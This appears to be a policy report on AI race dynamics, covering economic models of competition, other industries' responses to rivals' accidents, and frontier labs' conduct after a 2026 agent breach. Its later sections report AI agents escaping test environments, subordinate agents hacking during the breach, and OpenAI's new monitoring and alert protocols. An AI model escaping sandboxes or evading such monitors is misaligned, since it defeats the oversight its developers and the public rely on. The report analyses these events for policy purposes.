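Similar technology makes this kind of race more likely. Suppose each company's system has a 20% chance of being unsafe. If the two risks are independent, there is a 64% chance that both systems are safe and a 16% chance that only the rival's is unsafe. If the systems share all their flaws, the chance that both are safe rises to 80%, so the advantage of an early release matters more often. The chance that only the rival's is unsafe falls to zero, so neither company can benefit from being the only survivor. The leading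 labs train their models in similar ways, so their risks may be closer to fully shared than to independent.

Competition can also cause too much delay. When testing reveals little and the two systems are similar, each company wants the other to release first and discover the dangers. Choi and colleagues find that as the risk rises, companies go from releasing too early to holding back too much. When the risk is very high, neither company releases its system immediately, which is also what they would choose if they decided together.

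### Races in which nobody survives a failure

Many models of the AI race concern a catastrophe so large that no competitor could profit from it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety determines the chance of a disaster, which would leave every team with nothing. A team slightly behind can win by cutting safety, and more teams or more hostility between them can increase the danger.

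Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of a shared catastrophe may have no effect on the race. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *S* the share that goes to the second player, *π* the chance that the AI is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each player and *I* the cost of deploying the AI. The two payoffs are:

- First to deploy: *(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I*
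- Second: *SπV − (1 − π)D*

Both payoffs contain the same expected loss, *(1 − π)D*, so it cancels when a player compares them. Being first is better once *V* exceeds *I / [π(1 − 2S)]*, which does not depend on *D*. If *π* is 0.5, *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and the winner takes everything, the players will race for any prize above 20, although deployment has a positive expected value for the winner only above 120. Doubling *D* raises the second threshold to 220 but leaves the first at 20.

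Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would slow the race. It might convince both players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that loss would still cancel out. If each player believed its own AI was safer than its rival's, the disaster could even speed up the race, because each would want to keep the other from deploying first.

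The incentive formula gives a different answer because only the lab at fault bears *L*. Tan proposes adding such a cost to the race by making whoever deploys an AI without independent safety certification forfeit a deposit. In the example, a penalty of 200, twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, would raise the threshold for racing from 20 to 220, the point where deployment benefits the two players together. No company could deposit enough to cover a global catastrophe, but a smaller penalty would still raise the threshold.

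Tan also suggests sharing the prize, so that a lab loses less by coming second. But this could weaken the last-survivor incentive if a lab that caused an accident still received a share of its competitor's profits.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is more optimistic about a large shared risk. In its model, two companies can change speed at any time, and a disaster ends profits for both. The danger depends on how far the more advanced company is ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both companies race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high levels, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

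The two models differ mainly in what waiting achieves. In Tan's model, the rival will deploy anyway, so a player that waits faces the same catastrophe and loses the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that pauses while in the lead reduces the danger at once, and its rival may choose to pause when it catches up. Tan's result fits a winner-takes-all race that is already under way, while Fudenberg and Koh's applies when companies can observe and respond to each other's moves.

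Secrecy makes such restraint harder. A company that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break an understanding to go slowly. Armstrong and colleagues instead found that teams take more risk when they know one another's capabilities. But in their model, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't use what it learns to reward a rival's restraint.

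### Why one careful lab may not be enough

A lab that slows down alone removes only part of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs as AI goes from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing scientists in every field. In the main scenario, racing labs complete this transition in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would extend it to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. If only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals slow down somewhat, but the industry gets much less of the benefit.

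Gan's percentages illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of competition so that labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model also holds each lab's safety spending fixed and leaves out profits from serving customers, so a careful lab in it can't benefit from a rival's smaller accidents.

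More competitors can make the problem worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the same resources are split among more companies, the companies shift them from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, companies race even though the expected value of winning is negative. Mergers can sometimes help, but Perotti and Suarez's result suggests they have a drawback when accidents are smaller, because a merger rewards companies whether or not they have been careful.

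In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

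Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose safety more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. In a later analysis of about 340 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the participants were not running AI companies. Still, the results suggest that a lab that loses ground by being careful may not stay careful long enough to benefit from a rival's failure.

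*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes conditions that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety. Companies need to trust one another, share the benefits of cooperating and share the harm if nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little when a competitor breaks its word and the competitor gains little by doing so. A large reward for surviving a rival's accident could weaken some of these conditions, since a lab that hopes to win its rival's customers has less reason to share research that would prevent the accident.

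## How competitors in other industries changed their behaviour

Economic models give conflicting predictions about whether a competitor's failure makes a company more careful or more hurried. Records of product recalls, failed drug trials and accidents show what companies did, but few measure care directly.

### Medical devices after a recall

The most direct test comes from American medical devices. *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (Ball, Macher and Stern, 2019) used Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records from 2003 to 2015 to study how soon after recalls companies submitted their next product for approval.

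They separated minor from major innovations by the type of approval each needed. The maker of a minor innovation, such as a simple catheter, has to show that the device is at least as safe and effective as one already on the market. A major innovation, such as a heart implant made of new materials, normally needs clinical trials. The records contain 16,456 submissions for minor innovations and 191 for major ones.

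Ball and colleagues counted how many recalls the company and its competitors had issued in the two years before each submission, leaving out trivial faults such as labelling errors. They then estimated a timing model, which in simplified form is

*log(T) = constant + β × log(R) + other factors*

Here *T* is the number of days between one submission and the next, and *R* is the number of recalls. A positive *β* means companies wait longer to submit after more recalls, and a negative *β* means they submit sooner. The other factors include the company, the type of product and the year.

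For minor innovations, *β* was 0.179 for a company's own recalls and −0.245 for its competitors' recalls. The table gives the paper's estimates for an increase of one standard deviation in the number of recalls, a measure of how much that number typically varies. The average wait was 160 days for minor innovations and 641 days for major ones.

| Recalls in the previous two years | Next minor innovation | Next major innovation |
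|---|---|---|
| Company's own, all products | 76 days later | no clear effect |
| Company's own, same type of product | 197 days later | 1,477 days later |
| Competitors', all products | 42 days sooner | no clear effect |
| Competitors', same type of product | 13 days sooner | 335 days sooner |

These effects look large partly because they are for an increase of one standard deviation, or 422 competitor recalls, which is more than the average of 345. A single competitor recall brought the next minor innovation forward by only about 0.1 days. The 42-day figure also comes from scaling up the effect of a 1% increase linearly. The model's formula gives about 28 days for a one-standard-deviation increase. The estimates for major innovations are less reliable because they rest on few submissions.

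Almost all of the response to competitors' recalls came from companies with products in many medical fields. Ball and colleagues also say the response was strongest in markets with few competitors, though their 2019 draft omits the estimates.

Stern later presented a revised version, *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, which found that a recall delayed the company's own new products by up to 43 days. A one-standard-deviation increase in competitors' recalls brought new products forward by more than two weeks, but only at companies with a wide range of products and at publicly traded companies.

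Ball and colleagues illustrate the pattern with Guidant, which made implants that shock a failing heart back into rhythm. After several patients died in 2005, Guidant recalled some of its best-selling models, and it didn't submit a new model for six years. Its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new models in rapid succession. The recall may not explain the whole delay, since Boston Scientific bought Guidant in 2006.

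These findings don't show that the competitors took less care. A company can submit a device sooner by moving engineers from other projects or by cutting tests, and the submission date would be the same either way. The revised study found no evidence that the speed of submissions after a recall predicted the quality of later products. The FDA also reviewed each of these devices before sale. Most AI labs can release a model without such a review, so they could more easily save time by testing less.

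Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over medical devices had the opposite effect, slowing even competitors that nobody had sued. A recall can take a competitor's product off the market and leave its customers looking for another, but after a lawsuit, other companies know they could be sued too. Competitors might therefore speed up after an AI incident that leads to a suspension and slow down after one that leads to a lawsuit.

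### Drug trials that failed

A competitor's failure can also make companies retreat. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed more than 10,000 drug projects between 1997 and 2014. All had reached phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients.

When a competitor abandons a drug, the remaining companies can hope for a larger market share, but may also learn that their own drugs are likely to fail. To separate these effects, Krieger sorted the failures by whether the competitor's drug treated the same disease and whether it acted on the body in the same way. Krieger then used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare projects whose competitors had recently failed with similar projects whose competitors had not.

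| Competitor's abandoned drug | Change in the rate at which companies quit over the next two quarters |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same mechanism | +109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | no clear change |

Companies normally abandoned about 1.2% of projects per quarter, so most projects continued even when the rate doubled.

In 2018, the drug company Incyte announced that epacadostat, its cancer drug that blocked an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a trial of its own IDO drug, citing epacadostat's failure. Bristol-Myers stopped three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

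Krieger found no unusual rise in companies abandoning drug projects before competitors announced their failures. This suggests that companies were reacting to the news, rather than that similar drugs were failing at about the same time for the same reasons. Companies with better evidence of their own reacted less. Those running phase III trials, which are larger and follow phase II, showed no clear response to a competitor's failure in phase II.

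The results also contain some evidence of the opportunity Ball and colleagues describe. When few companies were working on a disease, the failure of one company's drug made competitors whose drugs used a different mechanism less likely to quit.

Ball and colleagues cite an earlier version of Krieger's work and argue that high profits, often with gross margins above 80%, keep device makers from retreating. The difference in what a failure reveals is probably at least as important. Doctors may have used a type of device for decades, so a recall usually points to one manufacturer's mistake, whereas a failed trial can cast doubt on every drug that works in the same way.

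The two studies also measure different decisions. Krieger measured whether a company continued a project, while Ball and colleagues measured how soon companies submitted their next product. A company could abandon a hopeless drug and hurry a promising one, so the findings don't directly contradict each other.

An AI incident could resemble either case, depending on whether it comes from one lab's carelessness or from a training method that all the labs use. But a lab that suspects its model has the same fault has less financial reason to abandon it than a drug company has to abandon a drug that doesn't work, because a dangerous model may still sell well.

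### Advertising after a rival's recall

Companies can also respond to a competitor's failure by advertising. Fang, Astvansh and colleagues give two examples in *How Do Brands Change Their Advertising Spending in Response to A Rival*. Other phone makers advertised aggressively after Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 in 2016 because of faulty batteries. When Toyota recalled cars with sticking accelerators in 2010, General Motors offered Toyota owners incentives to switch, although cars from some of the brands it promoted had the same pedal.

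In October 2014 Volkswagen recalled 563,605 New Sagitar cars in China because part of the rear suspension could break. Fang and colleagues tracked newspaper and magazine advertising for 62 similar models over 31 weeks and found a cautious response. Total spending on these advertisements fell by about half after the recall.

Competitors cut their weekly spending on advertisements about quality by 200 yuan per model in each local area, compared with average spending of 250 yuan over the whole period. They raised spending on advertisements about price by 70 yuan, compared with an average of 30 yuan. They apparently wanted Volkswagen's customers but didn't want to draw attention to the quality of their own cars.

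Competitors may have been wise to advertise quality less. Their models sold better after the recall, but gained less where the companies spent more on advertising quality. Fang and colleagues suggest that such advertisements led buyers to compare the advertised car with the faulty one. Volkswagen, by contrast, advertised the quality of its own similar models more, perhaps because buyers already suspected them of having the same defect.

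The recall affected all the competitors at once, so the study has no comparison group. It compares summer and early autumn with the following months, so end-of-year discounts could explain some of the extra price advertising. Fang and colleagues did find consistent results for another car recall in China.

An AI lab that promotes its safety record after a rival's incident takes a similar risk. If Anthropic had done so in the week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's own disclosure would have been even more embarrassing.

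### Learning from other companies' accidents

Accident rates are better evidence of care than submission dates or advertising. Madsen's *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* examined fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006 and found that mines learned from disasters at other mines as well as from their own.

According to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety*, a fatal accident reduced the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years, but reduced the chance at any American mine by only 2.5% to 3%. The smaller effect could save more lives because it applied to thousands of mines. The data include 938 fatal accidents, or about 39 a year, so a 2.5% reduction would prevent about one a year. A single mine would on average go 250 years without a fatal accident, so even an 85% reduction there would prevent very few.

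The improvement at the mine that had the accident disappeared after about five years. Madsen suggests that this was partly because 37% of the industry's workers left their jobs each year, taking their memories of the accident with them. At other mines, the effect grew stronger after three or four years, probably because regulation tightened, so some of the apparent learning may have been compliance with new rules.

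Airlines also learned from one another. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied 64 airlines between 1990 and 2007. The Enterprise's *BYU study* reports that airlines improved their safety after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) adds that airlines paid more attention to risks that had already caused accidents than to risks that might cause one in the future.

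This result is worrying for AI because many AI incidents are near misses. Other labs may learn little from a model that escapes a test without doing harm, even if the same fault could later cause a disaster.

*My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025) reports that between 1975 and 2001, American freight railroads learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own, mainly through regulation and the recommendations of outside investigators. Dahlin and Baum's earlier paper, *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes* (2007), found that railroads learned more from others when their own accident rates were far from their targets.

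A company that has just had an accident may want to hide the cause, and its competitors can see only the damage. An outside investigator can find out what happened and tell everyone. METR and Redwood Research did something similar when they published their analysis of the Hugging Face breach, but they had no power to make other labs act on it.

### The nuclear operators' institute

After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the American nuclear industry set up a permanent organisation to spread safety lessons and check that companies applied them. On 28 March 1979, a valve at the plant stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted.

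Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there made the same mistake but realised it in time. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

By the end of 1979, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collected reports of faults and sent warnings to every plant. Its inspectors, who included engineers on loan from other power companies, visited each plant every year or two. They watched people work for about two weeks and compared the plant with the best in the industry, a higher standard than the law required.

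The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations graded nuclear plants from 1 (best) to 5 and reported the results to each company's chief executive. It didn't publish the grades, so staff could speak to inspectors more freely. But the chief executives learned how their plants compared at a private annual meeting, where those with badly run plants had to face people whose businesses they were putting at risk.

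After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused new operating licences and ordered expensive changes at plants across the country. Operators feared that another serious accident anywhere could close them all, and they couldn't easily leave the business because a reactor that cost billions of dollars had no other use. Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from how the operators saw themselves.

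Embarrassment did not always make companies improve. INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, failed to fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told Philadelphia Electric's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left.

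The nuclear industry's mutual insurer also required its members to belong to INPO and considered INPO's grades when it set premiums. Trout recommends a similar arrangement for the largest AI developers. The strongest pressure on plant operators was knowing that the regulator could close a plant if they ignored INPO.

American reactors became more reliable in the following decades. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002, and emergency shutdowns became far less frequent. INPO's contribution is hard to separate out because every operator belonged to it and government rules became stricter at the same time.

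INPO also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had been growing for years despite visits from INPO and government inspectors.

### Which conditions AI companies share

Frontier labs share only some of the conditions that made INPO effective:

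| Condition | Nuclear operators | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| One company's accident threatens the others | Yes | Partly: regulators have put demands on other labs, but business customers have barely reacted |
| Companies have little reason to want a rival's customers | Yes: most had regional monopolies when INPO began | No |
| Everyone who could cause a major accident can be made to join | Yes, within the US | No: developers in other countries could stay out |
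| Inspectors know what good practice looks like | Mostly: reactors were similar and the US Navy had long experience | Not yet |
| An insurer rewards good grades | Yes | No comparable mutual insurer |
| A regulator can stop a company that ignores criticism | Yes | Only sometimes, as with the suspension of Anthropic's Fable |

Competition is probably the largest obstacle. A power company gained few customers when another company's reactor closed, so it could lend out its best engineers and share what it knew. An AI lab that hopes to win its rivals' customers has less reason to do either, and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers spend two weeks examining its unreleased models.

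Independent inspectors could protect those secrets, but they would still need a way to make labs follow their advice. Without a strong regulator or insurer, the main pressure on labs to comply would be their fear of one another's accidents. That fear is likely to be weaker than it was among nuclear operators, because OpenAI's competitors lost few, if any, business customers as a result of its breach.

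## What AI companies did after their rivals' incidents

OpenAI's competitors lost so little business from the Hugging Face breach that any caution they showed afterwards probably had other causes. They had also seen AI companies fail in public before. Those failures, and Google's actions in the years after the first one, show how a careful company can leave a market to a less careful one.

### Tay, Galactica and Google's delay

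In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and let it learn from the people who wrote to it. Users taught it racist and antisemitic slogans, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model that wrote scientific text. Researchers got it to produce confident nonsense with invented references, and Meta took down the public demo after three days.

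OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks later. It invented facts too, but people liked it. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users within about two months.

Google presented a chatbot model called LaMDA in May 2021 and could have been the first to release one to the public, but it didn't. According to a Wall Street Journal account from March 2023, two of LaMDA's developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, wanted to give outsiders access. Executives rebuffed them, saying at least once that the program fell short of Google's safety and fairness standards. Google's caution didn't keep such a chatbot off the market, because both men left and founded Character.AI, which sold one. Parents later sued that company over teenagers' suicides.

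CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because wrong answers carried more reputational risk for it. Google's parent company had revenue of about $283 billion in 2022, so losing a thousandth of its sales to a scandal would have cost it more than OpenAI earned all year.

It's less clear that Tay or Galactica made Google cautious. Google had its own controversies, such as an engineer's claim in 2022 that LaMDA was conscious. It also had a business reason to delay releasing a chatbot, since people who get a direct answer may click on fewer search advertisements. ChatGPT also differed from Galactica in that OpenAI had used human ratings to train it to refuse many harmful requests, and offered it as a research preview instead of an authority on science.

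Google reacted much faster to ChatGPT's success than it had to any company's failure. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained an error about a telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public the next month.

Despite the delay, Google's Gemini, the successor to Bard, had about a quarter of the daily users of chatbot apps in the US in early 2026, though ChatGPT was still well ahead. By then OpenAI had grown and had more to lose.

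### Promises that depend on competitors

Most frontier labs publish safety frameworks that promise to add safeguards, or to stop, when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Several weakened those promises before the Hugging Face breach. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the new condition, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic would delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

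This makes the promise weakest in a close race, when companies are probably most tempted to cut corners. It also means that if a competitor paused long enough to give Anthropic a significant lead, Anthropic's promise to delay would apply again.

In July the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, published seven outside reviewers' grades of AI companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+.

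Competitor clauses make the link to other labs explicit. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of these referred to competitors' models in some way. Three of the frameworks had this wording at the time:

| Company | When the clause applies | What the lab may do |
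|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| OpenAI | Another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards | "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
| Google DeepMind | Its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | Recommended security levels "may be adjusted" |

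OpenAI attached strict conditions to any change. It would have to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay "more protective than the other AI developer". Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Even under OpenAI's conditions, one lab's lower standard can spread. Suppose four labs each receive 1,000 dangerous requests a month and block 99% of them, so 40 requests succeed each month. If one lab starts blocking only 90%, the total rises to 130. If the other three then drop to 91%, which is still more protective than the first lab, the total rises to 370. The three labs that followed would have added 240 successful requests a month, compared with 90 from the first.

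The labs argue in their defence that their own safeguards achieve little once an equally capable model is available without such safeguards. If everyone with a dangerous request moved to the lab with the weakest safeguards, 400 of the 4,000 requests would succeed there, however strict the other three labs were. Williams and colleagues doubt that people who want to misuse AI always know which model has the weakest safeguards or can easily switch to it.

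The defence fails for accidents. Someone who gets harmful medical advice from a chatbot wasn't looking for the least safe one, so every lab that lowers its safeguards exposes more people. Each additional model that might escape control also adds risk. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

A lab would also struggle to apply its clause accurately, since it may know little about a competitor's safeguards. Even its own models are hard to assess. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before determining whether the model needed them.

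An incident could provide the missing evidence. A breach like OpenAI's reveals weak safeguards at a lab with very capable models, which is roughly the situation these clauses describe, so competitors could cite it as a reason to lower their own standards. No lab seems to have announced doing so in 2026, possibly in part because of fear of lawsuits. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that recognised a risk and later weakened its safeguards could hardly call the harm unforeseeable.

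Companies may also copy a rival's caution. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model, which had found thousands of security flaws in software, to only about 40 large technology companies. A week later OpenAI limited its own new cybersecurity model to selected partners, as AFP (2026) reported. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or both may have seen the same danger.

### What changed after the breach

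From July to November, the labs said a great deal about slowing down. The table separates their statements from their actions.

| Date in 2026 | Statements | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| 24–28 July | Researchers demand details from OpenAI; lab employees ask for ways to slow AI | |
| Late July to early August | | Anthropic and Meta disclose incidents of their own |
| 7–18 August | Anthropic says its safeguards make a pause unnecessary | OpenAI restricts work on Astra and reports a two-week pause in some training |
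| 12 September | Heads of four labs endorse a slower pace | Anthropic commits to outside evaluators; OpenAI postpones its stock market listing |
| Late September | Six companies sign a White House accord | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models; Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 |
| November | Anthropic's chief executive proposes a law to limit the speed of AI development | Anthropic reveals a training delay; both labs release new flagship models |

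Three days after OpenAI admitted its role, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported calls for a fuller account. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and by then chief scientist of the AI startup Thinking Machines, wanted a detailed transcript and asked whether the agent in charge had known that its subordinate agents were hacking. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also wanted answers.

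Schulman was the clearest competitor among them. A rival gains from such a demand because it can learn how to avoid the same accident and because the accident stays in the news. OpenAI promised a technical report and published one in August.

### Why one disclosure led to others

A lab that reveals an incident harms its own reputation, while competitors that stay silent keep theirs. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) calls this a collective action problem, in which everyone would learn more if all the labs shared their incidents, but each lab has a reason to keep quiet if it can't trust the others to share theirs.

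A rival's disclosure can change that decision, as an example with hypothetical costs shows. Suppose a lab that discloses an incident alone loses $10 million. If it stays silent, it has a 40% chance of being found out and losing $15 million, so silence is cheaper, at an average cost of $6 million. After a rival discloses a similar incident, the two share the blame, so the lab's cost of disclosure falls to, say, $4 million. Journalists and regulators also look harder, which might raise the chance of discovery to 60% and the average cost of silence to $9 million, making disclosure the cheaper option.

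In 2026, Anthropic and Meta reported incidents only after OpenAI had, which fits this pattern. Axios wrote in August that every major lab had reported cyber incidents, which would include Google DeepMind, but the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are the best documented.

OpenAI was not entirely free to stay silent, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. The breach also gave Anthropic a reason to look for problems in its old test runs and made any it found less embarrassing to admit.

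The companies still described their incidents as different from OpenAI's. Anthropic said its models had not technically escaped, because someone had given them internet access by mistake. Meta traced its case to a misconfiguration by an outside testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Both explanations may be accurate, but they also help the companies avoid sharing OpenAI's reputation.

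Avin and colleagues suggest letting developers report incidents anonymously to a trusted third party until the law requires disclosure. That would work better for small developers than for frontier labs, which are so few that the details of an incident might identify the lab. The White House's October order to disclose such incidents addresses the problem more directly, provided the labs obey it.

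### Two pauses at OpenAI

On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks, a level its safety framework calls "critical". It stopped some of its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model's development specifically because of cybersecurity concerns.

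A week later, on 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page report on its own risks. The company said it would not need a pause on its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* presents this as a role reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. But OpenAI had begun restricting Astra before Anthropic's statement, so it wasn't simply responding to its competitor.

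OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI would also now run automated detectors throughout all such training, and all tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they should pause the work. This rule addresses the failure in June, when on-call staff received a warning and let the test continue.

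These measures took resources, which makes them better evidence of caution than a statement. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and said the stronger security had caused "great cost and delays", though it is the only source for both claims.

The second pause came in late September, after OpenAI admitted to another series of incidents. OpenAI said it would resume training its most capable models only when it was confident it had better safeguards, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, most of which were not known to have caused harm.

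Anthropic released Opus 5.5 that same week, while its main competitor held back. It did so even though its own published test results showed that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic had designed those tests so that the task was impossible without escaping.

OpenAI's share of business customers held steady in October and Anthropic's rose by one percentage point, even though a careful lab might have been expected to lose customers to a faster one in this situation. A pause in training affects products that are months from release, so customers may not have noticed it yet.

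### The call for a slower pace

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after OpenAI's admission. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the first count of signatures on 28 July, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They signed as individual employees, although Axios later described the companies themselves as having joined forces to sign the letter.

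*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to create ways to slow AI development. It commits no company to anything. The main risk it raises is AI that automates AI research, and its short text does not mention the breach. It explains that the employees turned to the government because each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

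On 12 September, Amodei made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face breach could do catastrophic damage. He acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic, and wanted every frontier lab to act as if the breach had happened to it.

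His plan has three steps. Labs would first give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. Labs in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second would need government help, partly because competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law.

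*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how competitors responded within hours. Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also agreed, though Hassabis added that the details needed work. In an interview published that day, Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

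Of these replies, only the postponed listing involved a real sacrifice, and only if safety was the true reason for it. The labs also had a political motive to sound careful, since elections were 51 days away and some legislators wanted to ban the most advanced AI. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, he would conclude that they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition.

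Amodei thought that any slowdown by democracies should be no longer than American companies' lead over China's. In its February policy, Anthropic had applied similar reasoning to companies, promising a delay only while it had a significant lead.

The government preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

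By November, Anthropic had kept its one firm commitment and begun working with outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed a law requiring risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on self-improving AI. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported that Anthropic had also delayed training.

### Pressure from employees

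Amodei's second essay describes a way for caution to spread that doesn't depend on customers. When people choose a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "race to the top".

OpenAI had reason to worry about keeping its staff. In the months around the breach, it lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior people who had worked on safety or alignment. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. If he is right, a lab can lose researchers over an incident even while its sales grow.

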